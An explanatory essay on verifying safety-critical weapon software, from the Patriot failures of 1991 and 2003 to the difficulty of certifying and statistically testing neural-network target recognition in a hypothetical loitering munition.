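On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had no such data because they had chosen not to attach recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and they did not calculate when the system would stop working. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they sent users a message that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the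 attack.

Under any sensible specification, a wrong elapsed time is a fault in the code. Coverage tests would probably have missed it, because every line can run in the first few minutes. A reviewer could have found it by checking the need for accurate time against every place where the program used the clock. A 20-hour test could have found it too, but the requirements gave testers little reason to run one. The designers had expected the Patriot to move often, operate for a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. Against such an aircraft, the same fault would shift the gate by only about nine metres after four hours.

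With a correct clock, the battery could have fired, but that might not have saved the barracks. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Kuwait, 2003

Twelve years later, on the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistakenly fired on a British Tornado, ZG710, that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent when the missile struck the aircraft at almost 18,000 feet, killing him and his navigator.

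The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a radio query to check whether the object was friendly and received no answer. The object met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

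The inquiry board listed eight contributory factors, none of them a coding error. The first was the Patriot computer's classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The second factor was that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

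Other factors explain why nobody corrected the computer. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they saw less of the surrounding air traffic than other crews did. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals that could have shown the aircraft was friendly. The Tornado's transponder had to answer the other signal, but it had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The planning of flight routes near Patriot batteries also contributed, as did misleading instructions for aircrews flying without a working transponder.

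*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004), however, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful to an engineer. A working transponder would have saved this aircraft, but transponders will sometimes fail, and a system that treats a missing reply as evidence of hostility has to allow for that.

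The Dhahran failure was a calculation error, but in Kuwait, as far as the inquiry found, the software applied its criteria as written, and the criteria were wrong for that war. Even if engineers had proved every line of the classification software correct, the crew would have seen the same symbol. To find this kind of fault, someone has to compare the specification with real conditions, for instance by flying a friendly aircraft with its transponder off through a normal landing approach while a Patriot crew watches. With narrower criteria, though, the software may miss a real anti-radiation missile that has an unusual flight path. Setting the munition's threshold involves the same trade-off between false identifications and missed targets.

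### When an AI writes the code

Programmers now also use AI tools to write ordinary software. People can read this code, trace it and sometimes prove it correct, unlike a learned component. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) has set the Pentagon's rule for such code since 8 September 2026. DoW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.

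The instruction classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and developers remain fully accountable for the code. Reviewers must look for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety problems before the code enters the program. The checks are the same as or similar to those for handwritten code, and they also apply to AI-generated tests. Checking the tests is important because a model that misinterprets a requirement may generate both a wrong function and a test that the function passes.

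The rule covers almost all of the department's software, but code funded by research and prototype budgets is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype drone's code can therefore grow for years before the rule applies, and by then there may be far more code than reviewers can read carefully. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction also encourages wider use of AI in development, which will add to the reviewers' work.

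Reviewers who approve a change by reading only the new lines can also miss faults, whoever writes the code. The Patriot's more accurate time routine was a good change, and such a reviewer could reasonably have approved it. The fault arose because other, unchanged lines still used the old calculation.

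## What changes when behaviour is learned from data?

The inquiry into the Kuwait shooting could criticise the Patriot's classification criteria because somebody had written them down. The loitering munition's neural network has no written criteria, only its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusted. Standards such as DO-178C and MIL-STD-882E assume that people first write down what a program should do and then write the program. Several checks that these standards require do not work on a neural network.

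### Examples instead of requirements

A programmer can turn the requirement "never attack after 30 minutes" into a comparison of two numbers, but cannot do the same for "attack only armoured vehicles". A typical thermal camera on a drone produces images of 640 × 512 pixels, so the software would need a rule that sorts lists of 327,680 brightness values into armoured vehicles and everything else.

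When behaviour is learned from data, the specification for the learned component "is a set of training examples", according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the work of an American expert committee. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can photograph every possible scene. Safety therefore depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two examples should get a response between their labels. For example, a network trained on a tank seen from 10 and from 20 degrees should also recognise it from 15. The assumption doesn't help with an image of a combine harvester if nothing in the training data resembles one.

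The labels are part of the specification too. People draw a box around each vehicle in the pictures and name it, and training treats their mistakes as correct answers.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ask what such software can be verified against. The usual answer is a second set of labelled pictures not used in training. But if the same team collected both sets on the same test range, harvesters will be missing from both, and the network will pass without being tested on them. The National Academies committee recommends that a separate team specify and collect the test data. This guards against one team's oversights, though two teams that have only worked in deserts may well overlook the same things.

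Engineers can also write requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of pictures of farm vehicles in summer, taken from a stated range of heights and angles. A reviewer can check whether a data set meets these requirements, but a network trained on it may still fail on harvesters.

### Tracing, coverage and small changes

DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements to the code that implements them, but a network's weights cannot be matched to individual requirements. Most weights affect the response to almost every picture, and no single weight stands for "has tracks" or "has a gun". A reviewer who opens the files will find a short program that multiplies and adds, which may be flawless, and several million numbers that no reader can interpret.

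Measuring coverage is just as unhelpful. A typical network repeats a calculation like this one many thousands of times:

```
sum = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    sum = sum + weight[i] * input[i];
if (sum < 0)
    sum = 0;
```

A single image will normally make the last condition true at some points in the network and false at others, so one test can satisfy even MC/DC for these lines. Testing every input is infeasible because the number of possible images from the thermal camera has about 789,000 digits.

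Nagy and Sivapragasam, the Navy safety engineers, concluded that a programme probably cannot complete the code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires for a learned component at criticality index 1. They recommended giving the component less control, but conceded that this is difficult because the component is often the only part of a system that examines the data.

Testers can check ordinary code close to its limits, but nobody knows where a network's boundary between "armoured vehicle" and "something else" lies, and a tiny change to a picture can move it across that boundary. Suppose, as a simplification, that the munition's score is a weighted sum of the brightness of 327,680 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.002 or −0.002. A person would hardly notice a change of 0.01 in each pixel. If the signs of these changes are random, the changes mostly cancel out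 and typically move the score by about 0.01. But if every change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the score rises by 327,680 × 0.002 × 0.01, or about 6.6, which would lift an ordinary non-target from 0 to well above the threshold of 5.

Real networks respond enough like simple sums for attackers to exploit the similarity. The National Academies report that by the end of 2024 researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to such attacks. Ordinary camera noise rarely lines up with the weights in this way, so the danger comes mainly from an opponent who calculates the change and applies it, for instance by painting it on a vehicle.

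### A network in a new place

A network can fail without being attacked if the data it receives in use differs from the data it learned from, a mismatch called distribution shift. The National Academies committee gives three causes: gaps in the training data, training simulations that differ from reality, and changes in the mix of situations. Training reduces the average error, which usually means more errors on rare objects. A network trained on only a few examples of harvesters may therefore do badly over farmland in August, when harvesters are common.

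A network may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If developers photographed every tank on the same muddy range, their network could learn to recognise mud, and test pictures from that range would not reveal the problem. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) warns that infrared detectors for small targets are prone to such shortcuts because the targets have few distinctive features. Testers can look for shortcuts by changing the background of a picture and checking whether the network's answer changes.

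Two recent experiments indicate how much accuracy a detector can lose. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern detector trained to find vehicles in infrared pictures from drones. The training pictures came from three collections and were mostly taken from heights of 80 to 120 metres. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many vehicles a detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how accurately it places its boxes. On new pictures from the same three collections, the detector scored 63.3 mAP.

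The researchers then tested it on two other collections. Kust4K resembles the training data, while VTUAV contains pictures from only 5 to 20 metres up. They also tried adding various kinds of pictures from these collections to the training data:

| Added to the training data | Score on Kust4K | Score on VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour pictures turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Artificial infrared pictures made from colour ones | 60.1 | 38.4 |
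| Real infrared pictures | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The fall from 63.3 to 25.6 overstates the effect of the shift, because the VTUAV pictures may be harder for any detector. Comparing the top and bottom rows is fairer, and it shows that the detector lost a quarter of its achievable score on Kust4K and half on VTUAV when the data were unfamiliar. Grey versions of colour pictures recovered a good part of the loss even though they contain no information about heat, so much of the problem must have been unfamiliar viewpoints and scenes. A loitering munition changes its viewpoint in every attack, because it circles high up and then dives.

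The second experiment, in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), tested eight families of detectors, all trained on civilian pictures. The 3,316 test frames, recorded in France and Norway, show people, cars and armoured vehicles such as the T-72 tank, sometimes behind trees or in rain. The frames are not public, so no developer could have trained on them. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3% under a lenient rule for placing boxes. For small objects seen from the air, none exceeded 10% under a stricter rule.

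These scores partly depend on how the researchers counted errors. Some detectors found a tank but drew a box that left out its gun barrel. The stricter rule can count this as an error, though it hardly matters to a soldier. The experiment also didn't test any detectors trained on military pictures, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from training on civilian ones.

Losses can be far greater. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports results for one detector on four data sets, including satellite pictures of tiny ships. The overlap between the pixels the detector marked and the real targets ranged from 0.608 to 0.001, where 1 is perfect.

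Performance may be higher or lower in real use than in tests, and a test score alone does not indicate which. Kroll and Berzins write that performance in real use is necessarily lower, but that is too strong, since a real desert may be easier than a cluttered test range.

### What a score of 0.93 means

A detector's score usually comes from a formula that squeezes the network's output into the range between 0 and 1. The formula does not guarantee that a detection with a score of 0.93 has a 93% chance of being correct. A score is calibrated if it matches how often detections with that score are correct. To check this, testers can collect 1,000 detections with scores of about 0.93 and count how many are correct. If about 930 are, the detector is calibrated at that score.

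Calibration holds only for the mix of objects used to establish it. If developers used equal numbers of armoured vehicles and other objects, a score of 0.93 means odds of 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1, that the object is an armoured vehicle. If the munition then meets 200 other objects for every armoured vehicle in flight, the odds are 200 times lower, about 1 to 15, which is a probability of about 6%. Developers can correct for this if they know the mix, but it differs between a desert and a town. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, as long as the data closely matches what the component will meet after deployment.

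Even a perfectly calibrated score is accurate only on average across a group of objects, and may be badly wrong about some of them. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 objects as tanks, each with a score of 0.93. If 930 are tanks and the other 70 are all harvesters, the detector is calibrated at that score but wrong about every harvester in the group.

Developers can add a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an object is unlike anything in the training data. The detector has a similar weakness, because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. A harvester may differ from a tank in ways the network never learned to represent, and then the alarm does not sound. Developers can test the detector with unfamiliar objects they choose, but according to the committee, they cannot check before deployment whether those objects are representative of the ones it will encounter.

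### Retraining

When developers discover the problem with harvesters, they will probably add pictures of harvesters to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can adjust any of the weights, so the response to any picture may change, including pictures unrelated to farming. In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer who corrects one function can often show that the rest is unaffected.

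For example, Liezenga and colleagues trained their detectors further on VisDrone, a collection of civilian pictures taken from drones in China. Their best detector's score rose from 18.7% to 25.8% on pictures taken from the air but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on pictures taken from the ground. Another detector, YOLO11, fell from 26.7% to 10.6% on the ground pictures.

Such losses are avoidable, at least on average. Eker and colleagues kept the old training data when they added the new infrared pictures, and the score on the original collections rose slightly, from 63.3 to 63.8. But individual results can change even when the average doesn't. If the munition's old and new networks both make five errors per million objects, the new network may misjudge entirely different objects. A commander who has learned to avoid farmland during the harvest would then be taking precautions against the old network's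 errors rather than the new one's.

The earlier test results are evidence about the old network, so the military has to repeat the tests across the whole operating domain to make the same claims about the new one. Yet according to the National Academies, developers of systems that keep encountering unfamiliar objects must detect those objects, collect data on them and retrain. An opponent who introduces a new vehicle or new camouflage every month could force a military to choose between a fully tested network and one trained on the current targets.

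### What military engineers lack

Engineers who develop and certify American weapons have described these gaps. In *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, Schumeg (2022) called for new methods to analyse and certify training data. He works at the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops guns, ammunition and other conventional weapons. The Army must certify that a weapon is safe, suitable and supportable before issuing it to troops. Schumeg noted that the required level of rigor needs adapting to the way developers build AI.

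In *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Schumeg and Werner (2023) listed finding certified data among the challenges. They wrote that a data set should be complete and certified before anyone trains a model on it, but that the available sets may be too sparse to meet the requirements. They proposed data readiness levels and said the Armaments Center was still working on basic methods to verify and validate data for safety-critical functions in armaments.

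The center had also hired two teams to develop measures of data quality over six months. Their proposals included the share of values that are not missing, the accuracy of the labels, the share of samples that are unique and the balance between classes. These checks are sensible, but none compares the data with the operating domain, so a data set with no harvesters could pass them all.

In 2021 Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that no guidance existed for analysing the safety of learned functions, and that this would prevent the functions from being certified.

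### How large the gap is

A National Academies committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot reach an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The committee reports that the best vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a well-known collection of everyday photographs, which is an error rate of 3%.

The conclusion is sound, but the first figure, from a 2019 paper by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The first guess was right only about 84% of the time. On the other hand, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them nearly identical breeds of dog, while the munition makes a single yes-or-no decision and can use a high threshold. One in a billion is also far stricter than the munition's limit of one error per 200,000 non-targets.

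Even so, an error rate of 3% would be 6,000 times that budget, and more data will hardly reduce it enough. Accuracy often improves in a regular pattern as the amount of data grows. If errors halved with every tenfold increase in pictures (an invented but not absurd rate), reducing them by a factor of 6,000 would take more than a trillion times as many pictures.

The committee therefore wants engineers to assume that the learned component will make mistakes and to design the rest of the system around them. Other sensors can help when the camera fails, and a component that detects its own uncertainty can hand control to a more cautious one. The committee also recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, so that training cannot raise the average by doing worse on rare but dangerous cases. For the munition, "harvester at dusk" would have its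 own target if someone had included it in the list of scenarios.

### Generative models

A detector outputs labels from a fixed list, but a generative model produces text, images or plans, and testers cannot list all its possible outputs in advance. In a weapon, such a model might turn a commander's order into a search plan or determine what the weapon does when a target disappears.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) argues that generative models are highly unsuitable for weapons. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, objects that they are not deterministic, so the same input can lead to different outputs. She adds that they cannot reliably reason about space, do mathematics or check their own work.

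The objection about determinism is partly right. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next one, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "attack" has a probability of 60% and "wait" 40%, two identical runs will disagree 48% of the time. Engineers can switch off the random draw and always take the most probable word, but runs can still differ. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which is enough to change the choice when two words are almost equally probable. On a shared server, the order may depend on how many other requests are waiting.

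Getting different answers to the same input is an engineering problem with a known solution. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same request to a large language model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and received 80 different answers. After its engineers made the order of the calculations independent of the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical. Cummings also describes neural networks in general as inherently non-deterministic, which is incorrect, because a network with fixed weights and fixed arithmetic always gives the same answer to the same picture. Determinism helps investigators by making a failure repeatable, but it does not help anyone predict the network's answer to an untested picture.

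Her evidence on reasoning is old. It comes from studies dated 2020 to 2024, several of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Her source for the claim that GPT-4 gets at most 53% of spatial tasks right is a 2023 paper about programs that draw pictures from text. Generative models have improved a great deal since then, especially in mathematics. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It is no longer reasonable to say that these models cannot do the mathematics a weapon needs, and ordinary software can do most of it anyway.

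A weapon, however, needs a very low failure rate on routine tasks, and success on hard problems is weak evidence of that. New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, says the remaining problems include benchmark gains that come without guarantees, unstable scores and difficulty transferring results to the real world. A model that handled 999 of 1,000 objects correctly would be a great improvement on the models Cummings cites, but its error rate would still be 200 times what the munition is allowed.

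Cummings's experience with self-driving cars supports the case for caution better than the old language-model studies do. In about half of the 2023 Californian crashes she classified, another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind after the car had braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. She says the developers had not anticipated this kind of crash, which emerged only on public roads. Her figures do not show how often the cars crashed overall, and the false detections are inferred from the braking. The crashes are still a reason for caution, because the developers had plenty of data from real streets and a military will have much less from real battles.

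## How much can testing show?

The munition's failure budget allows one false engagement per 1,000 flights. Testers can check this most directly by replacing the warhead with a dummy, flying the munition repeatedly over realistic terrain, and counting how often it dives at the wrong object. They can calculate in advance how many flights they need.

### Flights without a failure

Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in a false engagement, and that no flight influences another. The chance that one flight goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* flights in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.001, the munition will complete 1,000 flights without a failure about 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length proves little. Testers need so many flights that a munition above the limit would very probably have failed at least once. To claim with confidence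 *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be at most 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the number of flights:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

This is the formula for a zero-failure test, a series of trials that supports the claim only if none of them fails. Rounded up, it gives these numbers:

| Failure probability to rule out | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
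|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

At 95% confidence, the number of flights required is close to 3 divided by *p*. The munition needs 2,995 flights, or about 1,500 flying hours, in which it judges roughly 599,000 non-targets. That is expensive but possible. The 1965 fuze planners set a stricter standard of about one false engagement per 100,000 flights. Testing to that standard would take about 300,000 flights, thirty times as many as the military plans to fly in actual use.

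"95% confidence" means that a munition at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the tested munition has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

The test can also fail good munitions. A munition with a false-engagement rate one-tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of making at least one false engagement in 2,995 flights. To have a 90% chance of passing, a munition must average no more than one false engagement in about 28,000 flights.

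### The price of a failure

Suppose the munition dives at a bus on flight 2,000. If the testers had planned to allow one false engagement, they could still reach 95% confidence by completing 4,742 flights in total without another. They must choose this plan before they start. If they begin a zero-failure test and extend it to 4,742 flights only after a false engagement, the probability that a munition exactly at the limit passes rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

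*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that flew. If the developers retrain the network to recognise buses, the count therefore returns to zero. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long period of running without failures.

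### Where testing runs out

The formula becomes useless for the strictest requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

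Some engineers hoped to avoid this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures already found and repaired. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. To reach the flight-control requirement, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

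Voting among separately written programs doesn't solve the problem either, because their failures may not be independent. If they were, and each of three programs failed once in a million inputs, two would hardly ever be wrong together. But in a well-known experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than they would expect from independent failures. A short test can't establish independence. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. There is even less reason to assume independence for three networks trained on the same pictures than for three programs written by separate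 teams.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again before its first failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion more hours would first have to observe a billion.

The same arithmetic is well known from work on self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about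 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Measuring their injury rate precisely would still take tens or hundreds of millions of miles.

A critic on a mailing list for safety engineers called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would finish in 14 years. Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that the calculation is about whether to allow mass use in the first place. The same is true of weapons. A military that fires 100,000 munitions in a war will learn their failure rate, but too late to inform the decision to approve them.

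The munition's limit is far easier to test than these examples. One false engagement per 1,000 flights is 0.002 per flying hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. They also noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. The munition assesses a new object every nine seconds on average, while a computer might score a recorded picture in a hundredth of a second, or 599,000 pictures in under two hours. It is harder to find that many different objects and establish what each one is. At ten seconds per picture, labelling alone would take one person about 1,660 hours.

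### Adding what the engineers already believe

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use what engineers knew before the first flight, which a zero-failure test leaves out. The assessor states how probable various failure rates are before the test, then uses the results to update those probabilities. But nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, so the assessor has to make some of them up, and the conclusion depends heavily on these when the data contain few or no failures.

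Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only an engineering goal *g*, stricter than the limit *p*, and a confidence θ that the system meets it. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After *n* flights without failure, the worst case has just two possibilities: the munition only just meets the goal, or it is only just over the limit. The confidence that it is within the limit is then at least

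θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the munition's developers aimed for one false engagement in 10,000 flights, ten times better than the limit. The number of clean flights needed for 95% confidence depends on how strongly the assessor believed beforehand that they had succeeded:

| Confidence before testing | Flights without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
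| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A justified belief of 90% reduces the 2,995 flights needed by more than two thirds, though the comparison is loose because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With a 90% prior belief that the cars met a goal of being a hundred times better than human drivers, the required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million, but with a 10% belief it rose to 476 million.

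The last row of the table shows the danger that a claim can rest entirely on the assessor's initial belief, since an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however many flights succeed, because the assessor's stated belief doesn't cover lower rates.

A failure also increases the number of flights required by much more than in the ordinary test. Suppose the assessor also believes that no munition of this type could do better than one false engagement in a million flights. With a prior belief of 90%, one failure then raises the requirement from 830 flights to about 7,660. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, a good munition would be almost perfect and very unlikely to fail during the test, so a failure is strong evidence that the munition is not good.

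Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the type of failure matters too. Their classifier can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, much as the munition can attack a non-target or miss a target. If the test log records only "failure", an assessor may conclude that a moderate number of further successes will restore confidence. If the log also records the type, the same cautious method can require a thousand times as many. If the assessor has to allow for the possibility that a good classifier would never make that type of error, no number of successes is enough. Omitting the type from the log can make a cautious analysis dangerously optimistic, and recording it takes little effort.

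For ordinary software, this belief can rest on proofs and careful development, which sometimes justify thinking there is a real chance that a small program contains no faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this works for learned models, because failures in them are too easy to find. In a car, a simple emergency-braking system can support the belief instead, but target recognition has no such backup.

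A developer's record is another possible source. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, the chance that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if all *n* earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known. Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successful munitions. But "success" means meeting the goal of no more than one failure in 10,000 flights, and showing that for a single munition at 95% confidence takes 29,956 flights without a failure. Few developers will have eight such records, and it is doubtful that eight different networks are similar enough to count as one series.

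### Video frames are not trials

A developer could collect 599,000 pictures in five and a half hours by filming at 30 frames per second. If each vehicle stays in view for ten seconds, the film contains 300 nearly identical pictures of each of about 2,000 vehicles. A network that recognises a truck in one frame will usually recognise it in the next.

Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for such groups. If *N* observations come in groups of *m*, they are worth about *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The 599,000 frames are worth about 2,200 independent trials if *r* is 0.9, and about 19,000 if *r* is 0.1. With 2,200 trials, a perfect result would rule out error rates above roughly one in 740 objects, while the munition's limit is one in 200,000.

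Whole flights can depend on one another as well. If all 2,995 take place on one range in the same dry month, the munition may see the same forty parked trucks every day. Salako and Muhammad found that when an assessor has some doubt that trials are independent, confidence in the system grows with each success at first, but eventually falls and approaches zero after enough successes. An unreliable system tested in easy conditions would also be expected to produce a very long clean record, and past some point that becomes the better explanation. Testers therefore gain more from varying the place, season and vehicles than from adding flights of the same kind.

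### Other places and an enemy

The failure rate also depends on where the munition flies. A munition that attacks every combine harvester it meets can still complete all 2,995 flights without an error if the test range has no harvesters. Over farmland where one flight in 100 meets a harvester, its failure rate will be at least ten times the limit. Testing 20 different scenarios to the same standard would take 20 × 2,995, or about 60,000 flights.

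Test evidence from one place can reduce the testing needed in another. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for its safety claim there, and was then moved to a second city. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs about 19 million further miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor's strong belief that the car met its engineering goal applied to the first city, and a fairly vague belief that the second is no worse gives much weaker support. If a munition is moved from desert to farmland, the assessor would need very good reasons to assume that farmland is no harder.

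More test flights cannot show how often a network will fail when an enemy is trying to fool it. Suppose one object in ten million carries a pattern that makes the network classify it as a tank. A test with 599,000 random objects will miss the pattern 94% of the time, and in peacetime the flaw would hardly matter. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on a thousand decoys, or on a bus they want the munition to hit. The frequency of failure then depends on the enemy's decisions, so there is no fixed *p* to estimate. The military can hire people to attack the network, which is useful if they find a flaw, but if they find none, a more skilled group may still succeed.

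Strigini accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but still considers the calculation worthwhile because evidence too thin to support a claim under ideal assumptions is certainly too thin in practice. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a claim is excessive than for proving a modest one.

### What simulation can add

Testers can fly a million simulated missions overnight and put a harvester in every field. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, notes that simulation is also the only source of data on situations that have not yet occurred.

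Importance sampling makes rare events common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose harvesters appear in one flight in 10,000, and the munition attacks half of them. Harvesters then cause one false engagement in 20,000 flights. Testers would need to simulate about 6.7 million ordinary flights to measure that rate to within about 5%. Instead, they simulate 1,000 flights and put harvesters in 500, of which about 250 end in an attack. Harvesters are now 5,000 times too common, so each attack counts as 1/5,000 of an attack. The estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000, with about the same precision as the 6.7 million ordinary flights would give.

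The saving applies only to the danger the testers had in mind. Even if none of the other 500 flights fails, the failure rate from all other causes could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the munition's limit.

Adaptive stress testing searches for dangers nobody has listed. Engineers developed it for an American system that prevents collisions between aircraft. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, glare and sensor noise, and is rewarded for steering towards a failure by a likely route. Suppose the munition attacks a truck only after five particular disturbances in a row, each with a one in ten chance of occurring. Random simulation finds this sequence on average once in 100,000 runs. If the software's score for the truck rises a little with each correct disturbance, the algorithm can find them one at a time, in at most 50 runs. Without that gradual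 rise, it does no better than random simulation. Because the algorithm deliberately looks for failures, the number it finds can't be used as a failure rate.

Both methods depend on the simulator. In the harvester example, the munition attacks half of the real harvesters it sees. If simulated harvesters look cleaner than real ones, and the munition attacks only one in twenty of the simulated ones, the estimate will be ten times too low. The estimate will also be wrong if the simulator uses the wrong figure for how often harvesters appear. Running more simulated flights reduces random error in the estimate but doesn't correct either of these errors.

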